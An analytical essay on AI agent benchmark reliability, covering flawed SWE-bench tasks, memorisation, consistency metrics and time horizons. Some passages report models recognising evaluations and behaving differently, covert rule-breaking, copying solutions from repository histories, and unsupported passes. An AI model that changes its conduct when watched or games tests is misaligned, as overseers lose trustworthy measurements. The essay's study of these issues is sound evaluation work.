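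OpenAI warned at the launch that models trained on internet text had probably seen some of the tasks, because the tasks came from public GitHub projects. When progress later slowed, OpenAI investigated whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures.

### The audit of February 2026

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular details of the solution. The tests for one task from the code checker Pylint require a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things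 the description didn't mention. For example, the description of a task from the mathematics library SymPy covers one bug, but the tests cover three.

OpenAI chose these 138 tasks because a model kept failing them, so the 59.4% flaw rate doesn't apply to all 500. But it means about 82 tasks are flawed, which is at least about 16.4% of the whole set. Epoch AI had earlier been confident that only 5% to 10% were flawed, partly because the projects' maintainers had merged the original fixes. If no agent could honestly pass the 82 tasks, the highest honest score would be 83.6%. The best published score was within three points of that.

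OpenAI also found evidence that models had memorised answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter called "edit_only" that the description doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, and had other models check that GPT-5 hadn't given away the answers it was looking for. Given a task's identifier and a fragment of its description, GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task and its solution from the identifier alone.

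Faulty tests give an advantage to agents that have memorised the answers. On the Pylint task, an agent will usually fail with a good solution of its own but pass if it remembers the developers' code. The 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 unexpectedly solved make up 6.2% of the set, about as much as the rise from 74.9% to 80.9%. But it may have solved some of them by good guesses, and memory may have helped it on other tasks. OpenAI did not draw new issues from the same 12 projects, so the audit doesn't measure how far scores would fall on fresh ones.

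OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

### The replacement

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a set of longer tasks built in a similar way. In OpenAI's checks, models showed fewer signs of having memorised it, and none could reproduce a complete solution from memory. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that frontier models' scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks also rose quickly, from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

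OpenAI audited this set too. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while human engineers judged 249 broken, which is 34% of the benchmark. OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%, and it withdrew its recommendation. Another audit, in the blog post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15% to 24% of tasks were unsolvable. OpenAI's category was broader because it also included tasks whose tests accept incomplete solutions.

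The top score of 80.3% means about 587 successes. If the engineers were right that 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so the best model passed at least 105 broken ones. The engineers' main complaint about roughly 69 tasks was insufficient tests. Even if the model passed all of those, it also passed at least 36 tasks that the engineers faulted for overly strict tests or for incomplete or misleading descriptions. The model might have inferred the missing requirements from the surrounding code or remembered the original fix, or the engineers might have been too harsh.

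Copying is another possibility. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

The record of a run can reveal some passes of this kind. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) audited five agent configurations on 108 professional tasks. They looked for each correct value in the output of commands the agent had run, the material it had been given, and text it had typed in itself. Every model had some passes with no traceable computation behind them. Only 19 of the 84 recorded passes cleared all four of the audit's checks, but one check required stable results over five runs, so a pass could be rejected without being dishonest. The tracing can also miss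 an invented number if the agent has a script print it, because the number then looks computed.

### Task generators

An evaluator can avoid tasks whose answers are already published by having a program write new ones for each test. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) does this for 44 kinds of reasoning problem, from sums to Sudoku. Each generator produces a problem from a set of parameters and a random number. The Sudoku generator picks a number of cells to leave empty, between 30 and 50, then swaps digits and moves cells around. A solver finds all valid solutions, so the grader can accept any of them.

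Srivastava and colleagues say that each generator can produce more than 10¹⁵ different problems. They calculate that, even if a model's training data held nearly 10¹² problems, the chance of an exact match with a test problem would be below one in a thousand. They claim only that this protects against memorising exact problems. A model can still learn a method for Sudoku from other Sudokus, which they regard as genuine learning.

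The number of possible problems is a poor measure of how varied they are. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three pegs, the generator labels the pegs with letters. It can assign three different letters in 15,600 ways, and each counts as a new problem even though the puzzle is the same. The number of disks varies only from 3 to 12.

A generator covers only the variation that its author wrote in. Suppose the shop from the refund example writes a generator that varies the price, the date and the reason for the return. If its author never thought of customers who pay with two cards, even a million generated requests won't reveal that an agent always fails on them. The problems from one generator form a task family, so a claim about reasoning in general is based on a sample of 44 families. Such a claim also assumes that the 44 were drawn at random from all kinds of reasoning,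 but nobody chose them that way.

BeyondBench also adjusts problem sizes to the length of answer a model can produce, and leaves out problems whose shortest solution would be too long. This avoids penalising a model for running out of space, but two models with different limits may face different mixes of problems, in which case their success rates apply to different task classes.

### Fresh problems

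People also write new problems for competitions every year. The website MathArena tests models on recent mathematics competitions and on questions drawn from the latest research papers. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Math Olympiad and 74% on research-level questions. A model tested shortly after a competition can't have memorised the official solutions, because they didn't exist when it was trained. A high score on the new problems is therefore good evidence that the model's ability carries over to other competition problems.

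The drawback is that each competition has few problems. The Olympiad has six and AIME 2026, another competition on the site, has 30. A score of 90% on 30 problems has a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points. *Beyond Benchmarks* acknowledges that its sets of proof problems are too small to compare models reliably and uses them only to track the field's progress. A new competition may also be harder than last year's, so a drop in score could come from the change in problems rather than from models having memorised last year's answers.

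MathArena gets more problems from research papers. Each month, a language model turns new results into questions and checks, among other things, that the answers can't be derived from earlier work. A person then reviews the questions. For one type of question, the site had 103 from January to April 2026. Because the papers are public, models have to answer without web search. This makes the test less like real use, since a mathematician would probably let the model search.

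Evaluators can also keep tasks private. OpenAI recommends this and gives GDPval as an example. METR, a research organization that measures how well AI systems work on their own, has compared results on public and private tasks.

### Success in actual use

Generators and competitions produce new tasks, but these tasks are not a sample of anyone's work. AI companies have such a sample in the requests people send them. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) analysed a million conversations on Anthropic's website Claude.ai and a million exchanges through its API, the interface that other companies' software uses, all from one week in November 2025. Claude read each transcript, estimated how long a person would have needed for the work, and judged whether it had succeeded.

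Through the API, the success rate was about 60% for tasks of less than an hour and 45% for tasks of five hours or more, and the fitted line crossed 50% at 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, the rate fell much more slowly and would reach 50% at about 19 hours if the linear trend continued. Appel and colleagues suggest that Claude.ai users break long tasks into steps and correct mistakes along the way. The API data don't show these steps and corrections because each record contains only one request and one reply, sometimes from the middle of a longer session. Overall, 67% of Claude.ai conversations succeeded, compared with 49% of API exchanges.

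Users decide which tasks to bring to an AI, and Appel and colleagues point out that this can inflate the success rate. Suppose Claude can do half of the 1,000 tasks in some kind of work. If people bring it 90% of the tasks it can do and 30% of those it can't, they bring 600 tasks and it succeeds on 450, or 75%. An analyst who took 75% as the rate for all 1,000 tasks would overestimate it by 25 points. Selection can also hide progress, because people may bring a better model harder work, and the success rate may then stay the same.

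This selection doesn't bias a claim about the requests that people currently send to Claude, because those requests are the task class. But that class can change quickly. Anthropic (2026) repeated the analysis with data from February 2026, and PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening* summarizes some of the differences. The education needed to understand users' requests had fallen from 12.2 to 11.9 years since November. The average hourly wage for the kinds of work people brought to Claude.ai had also fallen since early 2025, mainly because more people asked simple questions about things like sports and the weather. A shift towards easy questions could raise the success rate even if the model stayed the same.

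A more serious weakness is that Claude judges its own work. A transcript may contain a plausible program without showing whether it ran properly. Anthropic's researchers compared Claude's ratings with a human researcher's on a small set of Claude.ai conversations in which users had given feedback, and used internal and artificial data for the API. They do not describe any of this data as fully representative, and claim only that the measures point in the right direction.

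The task lengths at which the lines cross 50% are sensitive to grading errors. If Claude wrongly accepts 20% of failures and wrongly rejects 10% of successes, a measured success rate of 50% corresponds to a true rate of 43%. On Claude.ai, the average task would take a person 3.1 hours and the success rate is 67%, so a line that reaches 50% at 19 hours falls by about one percentage point per hour. If the grader is too generous by five points at every task length, the true line crosses 50% about five hours earlier. The 19-hour figure also depends on extrapolation, so it is a rough estimate at best. The finding that success falls with task length is more reliable, though it could still be wrong if Claude judges long tasks more harshly or more leniently than short ones.

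### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Another check keeps the benchmark's tasks but has the people who would receive the work grade it. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The changes came from five models, the latest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each change. It counted changes that failed the automated tests as rejected. In a small check of such failures, maintainers would have accepted a change on only one of 27 issues.

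Maintainers don't always agree with each other or with their earlier decisions. METR therefore mixed in 47 of the original human solutions, all of which the projects had once accepted, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by this figure, so a model with a rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%. The adjusted acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the success rate in the automated tests, compared with 34.9 points before the adjustment. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the code that passed the tests.

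METR reports a standard error of 2.7 points for the 24.2-point gap, which is probably too small for a claim about new issues. METR treats each proposed change as a separate observation, although five models worked on the same issues, and ignores the uncertainty in the 68% rate. That rate is based on only 47 human solutions and has a Wilson interval of 54% to 80%, so the adjusted rate of 50% in METR's example could be anywhere from 43% to 63%. The result also comes from only three projects and four people. Still, the gap appears in all three projects and is too large to come from the adjustment alone.

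The maintainers rejected some changes because they didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and others because they were poorly styled or didn't follow the project's standards. METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their code after a review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the style problems. METR made the review somewhat more lenient by telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests.

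This gap comes from the definition of success. Memorised answers, tuning and a different task mix can't explain it, since the tasks and the code were the same under both criteria. A team that drew 500 new issues and graded the AI's code with automated tests would still overstate how much of it a maintainer would accept.

### Agents that recognise a test

All of these methods except the analysis of real traffic assume that an agent is as likely to succeed at a task in a test as in real use. That could be false if the agent can tell a test from real use.

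Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models a mix of transcripts from tests and real use and asked which were which. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for people. Models did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. In an example from OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning on the Django task that "hidden tests will check new behavior", although the task had not mentioned any.

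Recognising a test affects the estimate of an agent's success rate only if it changes what the agent does. OpenAI and Apollo Research reported in 2025 that models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, when they were more aware of being tested. This is evidence that awareness of being tested reduces misconduct, but it doesn't establish that agents fix fewer bugs outside tests. An agent may well try equally hard in both settings.

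If behaviour does change, the error can be large. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks when it believes it is in a test and 70% otherwise, and that it recognises 90% of tests and mistakes 10% of real requests for tests. It will succeed on 79% of test tasks and 71% of real requests. Adding more test tasks won't reveal the difference, however carefully the evaluator draws them, because the agent will recognise most of those as tests too.

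The software company can avoid the problem by sampling from live work. It lets the agent handle tickets as they arrive, picks some of the finished ones at random, and has engineers grade them by the standard they apply to each other's code. The agent can't treat the chosen tickets differently, because the company chooses them only after the work is done.

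## Whether a system fails on the same tasks every time

One run per task can't distinguish agent A, which always fails the same 30% of tasks, from agent B, which has a 70% chance on every task, because both score about 70 out of 100. Five runs per task can. On 100 tasks, an evaluator would see roughly this:

| Successes in five runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A (number of tasks) | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
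| Agent B (number of tasks) | 0 | 3 | 13 | 31 | 36 | 17 |

The evaluator can look for a common cause among the 30 tasks that Agent A fails all five times. Agent B fails hardly any task all five times, so she has no similar group to examine.

An agent with a 20% chance of completing a task will fail five attempts in a row about a third of the time, so five failures don't prove that it can't do the task. An evaluator can often find a feature that 30 failed tasks share by coincidence, so she should look for shared features in half of the tasks and check whether the other half have them too.

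### pass@k, pass^k and outcome consistency

*pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k runs at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed, each averaged over the tasks. The creators of τ-bench introduced pass^k in 2024. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, add a third measure, *outcome consistency*. If x is the agent's success probability on a task and E[…] is the average over tasks, then

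pass@k = E[1 − (1 − x)ᵏ]

pass^k = E[xᵏ]

outcome consistency = E[(2x − 1)²]

In the average in the last formula, a task counts as 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at it, and as 0 if the agent succeeds half the time. Outcome consistency also equals twice the chance that two runs at the same task have the same outcome, minus 1. Two runs by agent B have the same outcome 58% of the time (both succeed 49% of the time and both fail 9% of the time), so its outcome consistency is 2 × 0.58 − 1 = 0.16.

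| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| pass@5 | 0.70 | 0.998 |
| pass^5 | 0.70 | 0.168 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.16 |

Which agent looks better depends on the use. A programmer with reliable tests can run an agent five times and keep a version that passes, so she would prefer agent B, which has the higher pass@5. A shop owner who wants every customer with the same request to get the right answer would prefer agent A, which has the higher pass^5.

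An overall success rate gives only a lower limit for pass^k, so the evaluator needs the results for each task separately to estimate it. Raising the overall rate to the power k treats every task as having the average success probability. This is correct for agent B, since 0.7⁵ is 0.168. For agent A it also gives 0.168, although the true figure is 0.70. When success probabilities differ between tasks, the average of their fifth powers is always higher than the fifth power of their average, because the tasks on which the agent nearly always succeeds contribute almost all of the five-in-a-row successes.

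### Estimating them from a limited number of runs

Suppose the agent has succeeded in c of n runs at a task, and write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The unbiased estimates for that task are

pass@k: 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k: C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, k) is zero if a is smaller than k. The evaluator then averages over the tasks. With seven successes in ten runs and k = 3, there are 120 ways to choose three of the runs. In 35 of them all three runs succeeded, so the estimate of pass^3 is 35/120, or 29%. In only one did all three fail, so the estimate of pass@3 is 119/120, or 99%.

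The estimates are unbiased because any three of the ten runs are a fair sample of three runs, and the formula averages over all such samples. Cubing the observed 70% would give 34% for pass^3, but this method overestimates on average because cubing magnifies errors above the true rate more than errors below it.

Outcome consistency has the same problem. If an evaluator runs agent B five times per task and puts the observed success rates into the formula, she gets about 0.33 on average instead of 0.16, so an erratic agent looks steadier than it is. She can avoid this by finding the share of pairs of runs on the same task that agree, doubling it, and subtracting 1. When the software company ran 60 tickets twice in its pilot, the two runs agreed on 51 tickets, or 85%, which gives an outcome consistency of 0.70.

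Outcome consistency also depends on the success rate. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time can score anywhere from 0.16 to 1, but one that succeeds 95% or 5% of the time must score at least 0.81. An agent that fails every task in every run scores 1. Outcome consistency is therefore most informative when an evaluator compares agents with similar success rates.

### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues argue that a success rate leaves out much of what engineers mean by reliability. They took four properties from the standards for aircraft, nuclear plants, cars and railways: consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failures, and limits on how much harm a failure does. They developed twelve measures of these properties and used them to test 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026.

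The agents attempted a 165-question part of GAIA and 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. Most of the GAIA questions require an agent to browse the web, read files and combine several steps. The remaining 24 airline tasks were left out because other researchers had found errors in them. Each agent attempted every task five times, with the temperature at zero for models that allow it.

Rabanser and colleagues also changed the test conditions. They used GPT-4o to reword each task in five ways that imitated real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. In other tests, the agents' tools returned errors, or the agents received the same data with renamed fields and different date formats. For each kind of change, they divided the success rate after the change by the original one.

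Outcome consistency was low or modest for all the models, and pass@k was well above pass^k. The newest models weren't reliably more consistent than older ones on both benchmarks. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily while the overall reliability score improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order. Their use of computing resources also varied a lot, especially on GAIA.

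Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Princeton University's *Key Findings* page attributes this to larger models having more ways to reach a solution. Part of the explanation could also be that smaller models fail many tasks every time, which counts as consistency. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this for the models that were more consistent on GAIA's harder questions.

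The agents handled tool errors well, but this test seems to have been mild. The software introduced a fault into 20% of calls. According to the pseudocode in the study's appendix, it then made up to three recovery attempts, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. About 2% of all calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would therefore have returned an error to the agent.

Rewording the tasks lowered accuracy more. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, where an airline request leads to a narrow set of valid actions, but several lost a lot on GAIA. This complicates the idea that a system has a fixed set of failures, because an agent might fail a task in all five identical runs and succeed when a customer phrases the request differently. Real customers rarely use the same words twice. An evaluator who wants to know whether failures are tied to the task should vary the wording between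 runs.

### The corrected formula and the study's limits

The formula for outcome consistency in the February 2026 preprint was wrong. For each task, it divided the sample variance of the results by p(1 − p), where p is the observed success rate, and subtracted this ratio from 1. But for K runs that each succeed or fail, the sample variance is always p(1 − p) × K/(K − 1), so p cancels out. With five runs, tasks with four and three successes would both get −0.25, on a scale meant to run from 0 to 1. The corrected formula, (2p − 1)², gives them 0.36 and 0.04.

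In the version for the 2026 ICML conference, Rabanser and colleagues thank four readers for spotting the mistake. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan gave a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency. That range predates the correction, so it isn't comparable with scores from the new formula.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover only a narrow part of what agents do, and that another harness could produce quite different results. They used a language model to judge safety. They also describe their choice of measures as partly subjective, although they say they made it before running the experiments. Running agents at a temperature of zero may also make them look more consistent than they would be at the settings that maximise their accuracy.

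Another reason for caution is that the τ-bench results cover only 26 tasks. If an agent succeeds 70% of the time, the estimate of its success rate across the wider class has a standard error of up to nine percentage points, however often the agent repeats those tasks. Differences between individual models on the benchmark could easily come from the choice of tasks.

### Calibration and discrimination

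An agent might be able to detect its own failures even if they look random to an observer. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence in its result from 0 to 100 after it finished a task. They then measured two properties that people often confuse.

*Calibration* is how closely an agent's confidence matches its success rate. When a well-calibrated agent gives results 80% confidence, about 80% of them are right. To measure calibration, Rabanser and colleagues group results with similar confidence and take the gap between average confidence and actual success rate in each group. They then average the gaps, weighted by group size, and subtract the result from 1.

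*Discrimination* is the probability that the agent was more confident in a randomly chosen success than in a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. A score of 0.5 means the confidence ratings are no better than chance at ranking successes above failures, and a score of 1 means every success ranks above every failure.

An agent can be well calibrated but discriminate poorly between its successes and failures, or the reverse. If an agent succeeds on 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence, its calibration is perfect but its discrimination is 0.5, no better than chance. If it instead reports 95% for every success and 90% for every failure, it is badly overconfident but its discrimination is perfect, so a company could catch every failure by checking only the tasks with confidence below 95%.

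Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Anthropic's Claude models. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that was consistently underconfident. On τ-bench, all the agents remained severely overconfident, and only the newer Claude models had improved, and only modestly. Some of the apparent overconfidence on the full τ-bench set came from wrong answer keys, because an agent that correctly reports solving a task looks overconfident if the grader marks it as a failure. Calibration scores rose when Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty tasks.

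Discrimination (how well a model's confidence separates correct results from incorrect ones) improved on τ-bench but started from a low level. For most models on that benchmark, discarding the least confident results raised accuracy no more than discarding results at random, and only Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. On GAIA, most models had some ability to rank their results, but newer models were generally no better than older ones, and some of the most recent were worse. A model's average confidence can match a success rate of about 70% even if its confidence is no lower on the 30% of tasks it fails.

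These ratings came after the work, so they may reflect problems the agent noticed during the run, such as a website that didn't load or two sources that disagreed. Even ratings with good discrimination would therefore help a company choose which results to check, but would come too late to help it decide which tasks to give the agent.

### Computer-use agents

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) examines why agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing perform inconsistently. The paper tests them on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in operating systems, web browsers and office programs. An agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten. It therefore failed about 22% of the tasks every time and solved the remaining 42% in some runs but not others.

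In a separate set of three runs per task, the GPT-5 agent succeeded in 57.6% of runs and solved 45.4% of tasks all three times. Cubing its 57.6% success rate would have predicted only 19%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 70.2% of runs and solved 61.2% of tasks all three times, while cubing its success rate would have predicted 35%.

Randomness in a language model's output is one possible reason an agent succeeds at a task in one run and fails in another. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed this randomness from three smaller models by setting the temperature to zero and using software that produces the same output however busy the server is. Two models became more consistent and one became less so, but none became fully repeatable. OpenCUA, one of the models that improved, succeeded in 25.9% of runs but solved only 18.0% of tasks in all three runs. The computer can still behave slightly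 differently each time, and a small early difference can lead the agent to take different actions. Making an agent follow the same written plan in every run didn't reliably improve consistency either.

Cosmetic changes to the environment also affected some agents. When two of the three runs took place in an altered environment, the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. The GPT-5 agent's share fell from 45.4% to 41.6%, a drop that was not statistically significant, and Kimi 2.5's share hardly changed.

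Unclear instructions had a larger effect. If an instruction has several reasonable readings and the grader accepts only one, an agent that picks a different reading each time will seem to fail at random. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the instructions to state the success criteria. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 45.4% to 57.6% for the GPT-5 agent, from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude, and from 35.7% to 38.2% for Kimi. They took the criteria from the grading scripts, so part of the gain may come from telling agents about the grader's specific requirements, which a real user might not have.

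In another experiment, a simulated user explained what was wrong after each failure and let the agent retry up to five times. Kimi then solved 63.4% of tasks in all three attempts, compared with 49.6% when it learned only that it had failed. Some of an agent's inconsistency therefore comes from guessing what the user wants, and a company can reduce it by writing clearer tickets or letting the agent ask questions.

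### How much of a score is luck

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) measured run-to-run variation on four scientific tasks, such as estimating the distance of galaxies from images. To do well on most of them, the agent had to find a published specialist model and write the code to run it. The researchers varied the information the agent received, its reasoning, the instructions to check its work, the time limit and the size of its language model. They ran each of the resulting 432 configurations five times per task.

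In data pooled over three of the tasks, about 54% of the variance in scores among runs that made a genuine attempt came from repeating the same configuration, and the other 46% came from the choice of configuration. Including completed runs that hardly beat a trivial answer lowered the share from the choice of configuration to 39%. A developer who tries two configurations once each could easily mistake luck for an improvement.

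We can't tell from the 54% whether the agents resemble A or B, because it compares variation between runs with variation between configurations, not between tasks. It also depends on which configurations Wiedmann and colleagues chose. If they had tested a narrower range, such as only agents that got full instructions, the configurations would probably have differed less and luck would have accounted for a larger share of the variation.

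They also calculated outcome consistency, counting a run as a success if it beat the trivial answer by a set margin. Consistency ranged from 0.73 for the galaxy task to 0.99 for a task about classifying DNA sequences. The DNA figure is high largely because 99.5% of completed runs on that task succeeded, which by itself guarantees a consistency of at least about 0.98. On the galaxy task, 46% succeeded, which would have allowed a consistency near zero, so 0.73 means that most configurations either usually succeeded or usually failed.

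These figures leave out runs that didn't finish in time. On an RNA-folding task, consistency was 0.83 among completed runs, but 72% of the configurations finished only some of their five runs. If a missed deadline counts as a failure, as it would for someone waiting for a result, the agents were a good deal less consistent.

### The newest models

Most of these results come from models that have since been overtaken. In *DMAIC-Bench*, Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. The benchmark has 97 tasks from industrial quality control, and each model attempted every task three times. The agent analyses factory data in stages and has to check, for instance, whether a measuring gauge is accurate enough before relying on its readings. If a check fails, the agent must stop or switch to another analysis.

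Depending on the model, 23% to 37% of tasks were solved in at least one of three attempts (pass@3), and 10% to 29% were solved in all three (pass^3). The models solved some tasks in only one or two attempts, but they failed most tasks in all three. Even the model with the highest pass@3 failed 63% of the tasks every time.

The failures were especially consistent on 18 tasks that required the agent to switch to another analysis. Eleven of the 13 models solved none of these tasks on all three attempts, and the best model solved only two that reliably. In 216 of 234 first attempts, the agent calculated how well a manufacturing process met its specifications even though a chart had already shown that the process was unstable, which makes the calculation invalid. An evaluator can describe this failure in a sentence and expect it on similar tasks.

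The strict grader explains part of the pattern, because it counts a forbidden calculation as an error even if the agent leaves the result out of its report. Across the benchmark, agents made the right choice on only 19% of the decisions where a check had failed. Quality-control experts who audited a sample of reports estimated that the reports used invalid evidence at 47% of such decisions (interval 31% to 61%). A company that uses only the final report would therefore see fewer failures than the grader counts.

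### Consistent failure

If a company doesn't reroute the tasks that agent A fails or fix the cause, agent A fails as many customers as agent B, and its failures affect the same kinds of customer every time.

A known failure can still be hard to fix. Peng and colleagues told the agents that a justified early stop would count as completing the task. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on decisions where a check had failed then rose from 23% to 79%, but its accuracy on decisions where it should have continued fell from 82% to 67%. The other 12 models stayed below 50% on decisions where a check had failed.

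A chatbot that New York City launched in 2024 for business owners shows another weakness of measuring consistency alone. According to Rabanser and colleagues, it gave landlords the illegal advice that they didn't need to accept housing vouchers, and it gave ten journalists different wrong answers to the same question. They suggest that low outcome consistency would have exposed the problem, but their formula gives ten wrong answers a perfect score of 1, because all ten are failures. The success rate on that question, which was zero, would have exposed the problem.

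Consistency isn't always desirable even when the results are good. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time. They recommend that companies decide which measures matter for their own use and ignore the rest.

### Whether better agents become reliable anyway

Two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, so reliability needs to be measured separately. The exception is an agent that succeeds on every task, which is perfectly consistent and can truthfully report complete confidence. Rabanser and colleagues accept this exception, but point out that current agents are far from 100% accuracy on realistic tasks. They expect this to remain so because researchers keep designing harder tests.

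The sceptic has a stronger case when accuracy is high but not perfect. In their post, Rabanser and colleagues concede that people might tolerate a 1% error rate even if the errors were completely unpredictable. They answer that an agent working alone in a high-stakes setting needs between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy before reliability stops being a separate concern, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course for that. They don't expect reliability scores to keep rising in a straight line, which would take agents to 100% in about three years, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They say this prediction could be wrong.

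Under the corrected formula, a large enough gain in accuracy automatically raises consistency. This supports the sceptic on consistency alone, contrary to the post's claim that accuracy gains don't automatically raise the reliability scores. For example, an agent with 99% accuracy must have an outcome consistency of at least 0.96 and a pass^10 of at least 90% on the same tasks.

A high accuracy figure may not hold when customers phrase their requests differently, and it doesn't measure whether the agent can flag its remaining failures or how much damage they do. At a shop with 1,000 refund requests a day, 99% accuracy means about ten failures a day. Ten messages that send customers to a person would be a minor nuisance, but ten wrong payments might be reason enough to keep a person in charge of refunds.

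## Success rate as a function of task length

The software company's agent fixed 90% of the kind of bug that takes an engineer one hour on average, but only 20% of the kind that takes 12 hours. If the company published a curve of success rate against task length, a firm with a different mix of short and long bug fixes could weight the rates by that mix to estimate how often the agent would succeed on its bugs.

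METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the *time horizon*, the task length at which the curve gives an agent a stated chance of success. Task length is the time a skilled human needs to complete the task. The paper estimated that OpenAI's o3 had a 50% time horizon of about 110 minutes.

The curve uses length as a proxy for difficulty. The company's 12-hour bugs are also the ones that involve third-party software, and the agent may have failed them for that reason. If so, it might fix a 12-hour bug in the company's own code, even though the curve predicts failure.

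### From runs to a curve

METR's 2026 task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks in 79 families. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program grades the results. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. In a nine-minute task, the agent fixes the input files of a molecular simulation, and in an eight-hour task, it makes a tool for testing trading strategies run much faster.

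To find out how long a task takes, METR pays professionals with about five years of experience to attempt it. The task length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, reports that METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

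The agent then attempts each task, typically eight times. METR gives each task a weight of 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones. This is a compromise between counting every task equally and counting every family equally. The weights don't match the mix of work at any real company, but dropping them changes the horizons by less than 10%.

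Next, METR fits a curve to the agent's results:

probability of success = sigmoid(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the task's length, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and the slope β sets how quickly success falls with length. The formula is like the Rasch model, but it uses the logarithm of human time as the difficulty instead of estimating difficulty from the results. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and the probability of success is 50%.

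METR computes the confidence interval with a cluster bootstrap that samples task families, then tasks within those families, then runs within those tasks. It repeats this 10,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the resulting horizons as the interval.

The curve gives the average success rate at a given length, which is a poor guide to any one task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. If tasks differed only in length, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs on a single task would have either all succeeded or all failed. The actual share was 83%, which means that much of a task's difficulty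 for an agent is unrelated to how long the task takes a person.

### Converting a 50% horizon to an 80% horizon

Solving the formula for t gives the task length at which an agent succeeds with probability p:

p horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

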